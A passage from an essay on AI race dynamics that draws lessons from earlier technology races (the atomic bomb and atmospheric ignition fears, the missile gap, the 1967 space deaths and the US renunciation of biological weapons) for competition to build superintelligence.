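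None of these questions measures accepted risk, because none gives a probability of catastrophe. A voter who chooses the careful approach may be refusing a 1% risk or a 30% one, or may just dislike technology companies. A pollster could ask whether the United States should build a superintelligence now if there were a 1% chance of losing control of it and an 80% chance that China would otherwise build one first. Asking other respondents the same question with a 5%, 20% or 50% chance of losing control would show the level of risk at which support drops. Replacing China with an ally, or removing the rival, would then show how much of the accepted risk comes from the rivalry.

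## What earlier technology races show

Historians can now check what each side was really doing in several earlier races, which nobody can yet do for AI. The race for the atomic bomb is the closest parallel, because the bomb's builders wanted to beat a rival and for a time feared that their weapon might destroy the world.

### The fear of igniting the atmosphere

The Americans and British began their bomb projects largely because they feared a German one. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller, a physicist in a small group working with Robert Oppenheimer at Berkeley, noticed a different danger. An atomic explosion would be hotter than anything before it on Earth, and at such temperatures the nitrogen nuclei in the air might fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to fuse more nuclei, the reaction would spread around the planet. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough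 to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton.

Such a fire can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses energy as radiation. Hans Bethe, another physicist in the group, calculated that ignition was "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in a 1991 interview (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*). Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later did fuller calculations, deliberately exaggerating the danger by assuming that nitrogen reacts very readily. Even so, the air lost energy faster than it gained it at every temperature. The margin was less than three to one at the highest temperatures, but no bomb then planned could heat enough air to reach them.

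Compton is supposed to have set a limit on the risk. In an interview the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, he said it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Buck wrote that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was below three in a million.

Taken literally, Compton's limit of three in a million implies the opposite of "Better dead than Red", that the end of the world would be far worse than losing the race to Hitler. If he thought Germany had an even chance of building a bomb first, and that a German bomb would be just as likely to ignite the air, the formula for two equally careful rivals implies that he considered the end of the world about 330,000 times as bad as losing, compared with ratios of 10 and 100 in the earlier examples.

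There are good reasons to doubt that Compton ever set such a limit. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Nautilus points out that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of the interview took place. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but impossible. Bethe had once been less definite, telling a Senate committee after the war that ignition "seems extremely unlikely", according to Time.

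The episode therefore can't show how much risk the scientists would have accepted to beat Germany. They continued because they had concluded that this particular risk was close to zero. Some people building AI, by contrast, put the chance of extinction above 10%, more than 30,000 times the limit attributed to Compton.

Rivalry made it harder to check whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Ord (2022) notes in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that wartime secrecy ruled out external review of the calculations, and that the scientists had a motive to find the bomb safe because their country badly wanted it. He suggests that a second team could have repeated the work independently, while a third looked for the best arguments against going ahead. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report by Teller, Konopinski and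 Marvin to 1946, the year after the first test. The report still called for further work, because the argument was complex and the experimental data were poor.

In 1954 American scientists of the same calibre expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield 5 megatons, but it yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. Ord argues that such an error makes it hard to trust the ignition calculation completely. If there was a 1% chance that the calculation was wrong, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignition if it was, the real risk was one in 100,000, more than three times the limit of three in a million.

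The comparison is a little unfair to the wartime scientists. The Castle Bravo team were trying to predict a yield, so they could err in either direction. The wartime scientists deliberately biased their ignition calculation heavily towards finding danger, so only a large error that understated the danger would have mattered. AI developers can't yet make a similar calculation, because nobody has equations to predict whether a superintelligence would obey.

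### A project that outlasted its rival

Germany decided against a large atomic bomb programme in June 1942. Albert Speer, its armaments minister, later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stay under control. *Are you really in a race?* (Belfield, 2022) lists this among the reasons for the decision, but according to Nautilus, the German scientists mainly doubted that they could finish a bomb in time to affect the war. Hitler also joked about setting the globe on fire, so the decision is poor evidence that fear of catastrophe restrained Germany.

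The Americans did not know that Germany had dropped out of the race to build an atomic bomb, and Ord thinks they were right to race given what they knew. German scientists had discovered fission, their government had committed early to studying it, and Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States spent on the bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged President Roosevelt to act, said after the war that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing".

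By late 1944, American intelligence officers in Strasbourg had found evidence that Germany had no large-scale atomic bomb project, according to The New York Review of Books. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the work at Los Alamos to deter Hitler, asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Belfield writes that he was the only scientist to resign over this finding.

In *Rotblat Account*, taken from an essay about his departure from the Manhattan Project, Joseph Rotblat gives the reasons he heard from colleagues who stayed. Most often they wanted to see whether their theory would work. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. He believed that most scientists on the project were content to let others decide how to use their work. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving,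 so his colleagues could not easily follow his example. He also recalled that General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, said in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

The German threat therefore started the project but was not needed to keep it going. By the time it disappeared, the people involved had found other reasons to finish, and Groves had found another rival. A founder may sincerely say that only a rival makes the work necessary and still continue after the rival stops. A developer could guard against this by stating beforehand what evidence about its rivals would make it slow down.

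The Americans also began work on a second weapon because they did not know what Germany was doing. In late 1942 they realised that a reactor could produce radioactive material to poison an enemy's food, and they feared that Germany might have had a reactor for years. By mid-1943 several leading scientists were working out which substances would be most harmful and how to spread them. They stopped only when further analysis suggested that Germany was unlikely to use the method.

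More information would not always have slowed the race, because its effect depends on whether it shows that the rival is close. Ord thinks that good information about Germany before 1942 would probably have made the Americans hurry. He also thinks that if the Germans had known in 1942 how far the Americans had got, they would very likely have expanded their programme instead of dropping it.

### The missile gap

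In the late 1950s, American officials again overestimated a rival's weapons programme. In August 1957, the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead from one continent to another, and that October it launched the first satellite. A month later, a report to President Eisenhower warned that the United States was falling behind. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would almost certainly have several hundred ICBMs by 1960 or 1961. Such a force could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground and left the United States unable to retaliate.

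Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, worked 70-hour weeks on how to prevent such an attack. He turned down RAND's pension plan because he did not expect to live to collect it. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate found that the Soviet Union had four ICBMs, all at one site, while the United States had about 40. Belfield, who draws on Ellsberg's memoir, also describes an earlier "bomber gap".

| | American estimate of the Soviet force | Actual Soviet force | American force |
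|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range bombers, mid-1950s | Hundreds | 30 of the main type in 1956, 93 ever built | Over 2,500 |
| ICBMs, 1960–61 | Several hundred | 4 | About 40 |

Officials on both sides helped the error persist. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, claimed his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". In Washington, the Army and Navy doubted the Air Force's figures, but officials sidelined their objections. The government then classified the corrected estimate above Top Secret, so most who had argued for a build-up never learned that they had been wrong.

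Belief in the gap led the United States to build and deploy missiles in a hurry. Belfield guesses that this brought large ICBM forces forward by about five years, since the Soviet Union began its own build-up about that much later, but nobody can check that figure. The United States had deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The false estimate can't explain all of them, because the build-up continued after officials knew the truth, just as the bomb programme had continued after the belief that started it was corrected.

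The correction may also have alarmed the Soviet Union. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was ahead. A year later Khrushchev was putting shorter-range missiles in Cuba, within reach of American cities, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Belfield thinks the announcement may have contributed to the crisis. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba from invasion, so the announcement was at most one cause. If it was, he behaved like the laggard in the GovAI model, which gambles because it is behind but still close enough to gain something.

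Readers of Belfield's post objected that he had chosen cases in which the fear turned out to be false. Governments have also underestimated rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to take a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Belfield replied that he meant the stories as a warning, not as a count of which error is more common. The missile gap shows that intelligent people with access to secret information can be wrong about a rival for years, as some writers suspect American officials are about China.

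### The space deaths of 1967

In May 1961, six weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, President Kennedy publicly committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. On 27 January 1967, a fire in the Apollo 1 spacecraft killed three American astronauts during a rehearsal on the ground. On 24 April that year, the Soviet cosmonaut Vladimir Komarov died when the parachute of his Soyuz 1 capsule failed.

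NASA's review board could not establish what had started the Apollo fire, but thought an electrical fault was the most likely cause. It listed six conditions that had made the fire deadly, including the pure oxygen in the sealed cabin, the amount of flammable material inside, and the lack of a quick way out. The deadline was not on the list, but the board also found poor workmanship and reported that the manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes still to be made. That looks like haste, although bad management can cause the same problems without a rival.

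The board's silence about the deadline is weak evidence that the deadline did no harm, because NASA had appointed the board and asked it mainly about technical causes. The findings suggest that managers underestimated the risk, rather than accepting a high one to beat the Soviet Union. NASA had not classed the rehearsal as hazardous, because the rocket held no fuel, and earlier American crews had used pure oxygen without a fire. A tight schedule can make such a mistake more likely by leaving little time to question a practice that has worked so far.

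The evidence that schedule pressure contributed to the Soviet crash is stronger. None of the three earlier attempts to launch an uncrewed Soyuz had gone to plan, but the programme's managers put a cosmonaut on the fourth. The Soviet Union had not flown a crew for two years, while the Americans had flown ten crews in that time. The official inquiry blamed the crash on the parachute, which had jammed in its container. Historians using the diaries of Nikolai Kamanin, the general in charge of the cosmonauts, also describe political pressure to fly around the May Day holiday. A popular story that engineers had listed 203 faults before the launch rests on a much later account by a former KGB officer, and many historians doubt it.

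Both countries then stopped flying crews, the Americans for more than 20 months and the Soviets for 18, without any agreement between them. NASA rebuilt the cabin with a hatch that opened quickly and far less flammable material, and still landed on the Moon in July 1969. Rivals can therefore accept a long delay for safety, even with a deadline, if an accident convinces them it is needed. But both countries stopped only after people had died, and those accidents left the engineers alive to find the fault and fix it.

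### Giving up biological weapons

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up its offensive biological weapons, and it then destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union, its Cold War rival, had promised nothing in return. In 1972 the two countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its programme into the largest in history.

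Nixon's decision shows that a state can give up a dangerous technology in the middle of an intense rivalry, but biological weapons were unusually easy to give up. They are unreliable on a battlefield, where the wind can carry germs back to the side that released them, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the formula's terms, W was low, because a country without biological weapons would not be at the mercy of one that had them. Nixon also had reason to discourage a cheap weapon that poorer countries could have used against the United States. A government would find it much harder to give up superintelligence if it thought the technology would bring complete dominance.

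Belfield describes the Soviet programme, usually told as a story of cheating, as partly another mistaken race. Soviet officials believed that the Americans were ahead in genetics and assumed that they would break the convention too. The Americans had in fact stopped, but nobody could inspect their laboratories, and in a stag hunt restraint has little value if the other side can't see it. Their real sacrifice therefore did little to reassure the Soviet Union, the country it might have influenced most.

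Fear of the Americans was only one reason. In a reply to a reader, Belfield adds that the Soviet programme had created a large military and industrial lobby that gained from its growth and shaped what leaders believed about the threat. In the United States, closing the programme weakened the equivalent lobby. If the lobby mattered more than the fear, evidence of American good faith would have changed few Soviet minds, and inspections would have been needed mainly to catch cheating.

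The United States faced a hidden Soviet arsenal of biological weapons for about two decades, until the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. The known deaths were in the Soviet Union, where anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. The American decision to give up biological weapons probably did the United States little harm, because the Soviet Union never found a use for its advantage. A country that secretly continued towards superintelligence for as long, while its rival kept a promise to stop, might win outright or lose control of a system that nobody else knew existed.

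### How AI differs

Governments owned or directed the projects in all of these races, so Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme himself. AI development takes place mainly in the private sector with little oversight, as *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) notes. A president who wanted to stop it would have to compel several companies that compete with one another and with China. Governments have treated AI as a military contest, and the companies' involvement has added commercial rivalries to it. In 2022 Ord had hoped that AI might escape the dynamics of an arms race because the technology is not a weapon and companies would probably be more involved.

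Loss of control of frontier AI also differs from most of these dangers because it would harm the builder and its rivals alike. Planners who ordered too many missiles did not have to fear that those missiles would strike their own country, and a bad spacecraft killed only its own crew. The shared danger should make AI developers more cautious than the missile planners were. Atmospheric ignition is the only danger in these cases that was shared in the same way, and the scientists did stop to investigate it. But they could settle the question by calculation in a few months, and the answer allowed them to continue. None of the cases shows what people do when a shared danger of that size remains plausible after experts have investigated it.

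AI progress is also harder to track than missile numbers, because satellites can't show how capable a model is. Leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, so even a false belief that the rival is about to win could provoke an attack, as Karl Mueller points out in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

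Sarah Kreps argues in the same collection that the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how close a rival is, and that a faster, more open race might therefore be safer. Miles Brundage argues instead that speed is the danger, because it makes companies and countries cut corners. The missile gap supports Kreps's claim that uncertainty is harmful, but not her proposal for a faster race. Better intelligence, including photographs from the first spy satellites, ended that uncertainty without either country having to build faster. A similar mistake about AI could last longer, because photographs would not show how close a rival is.
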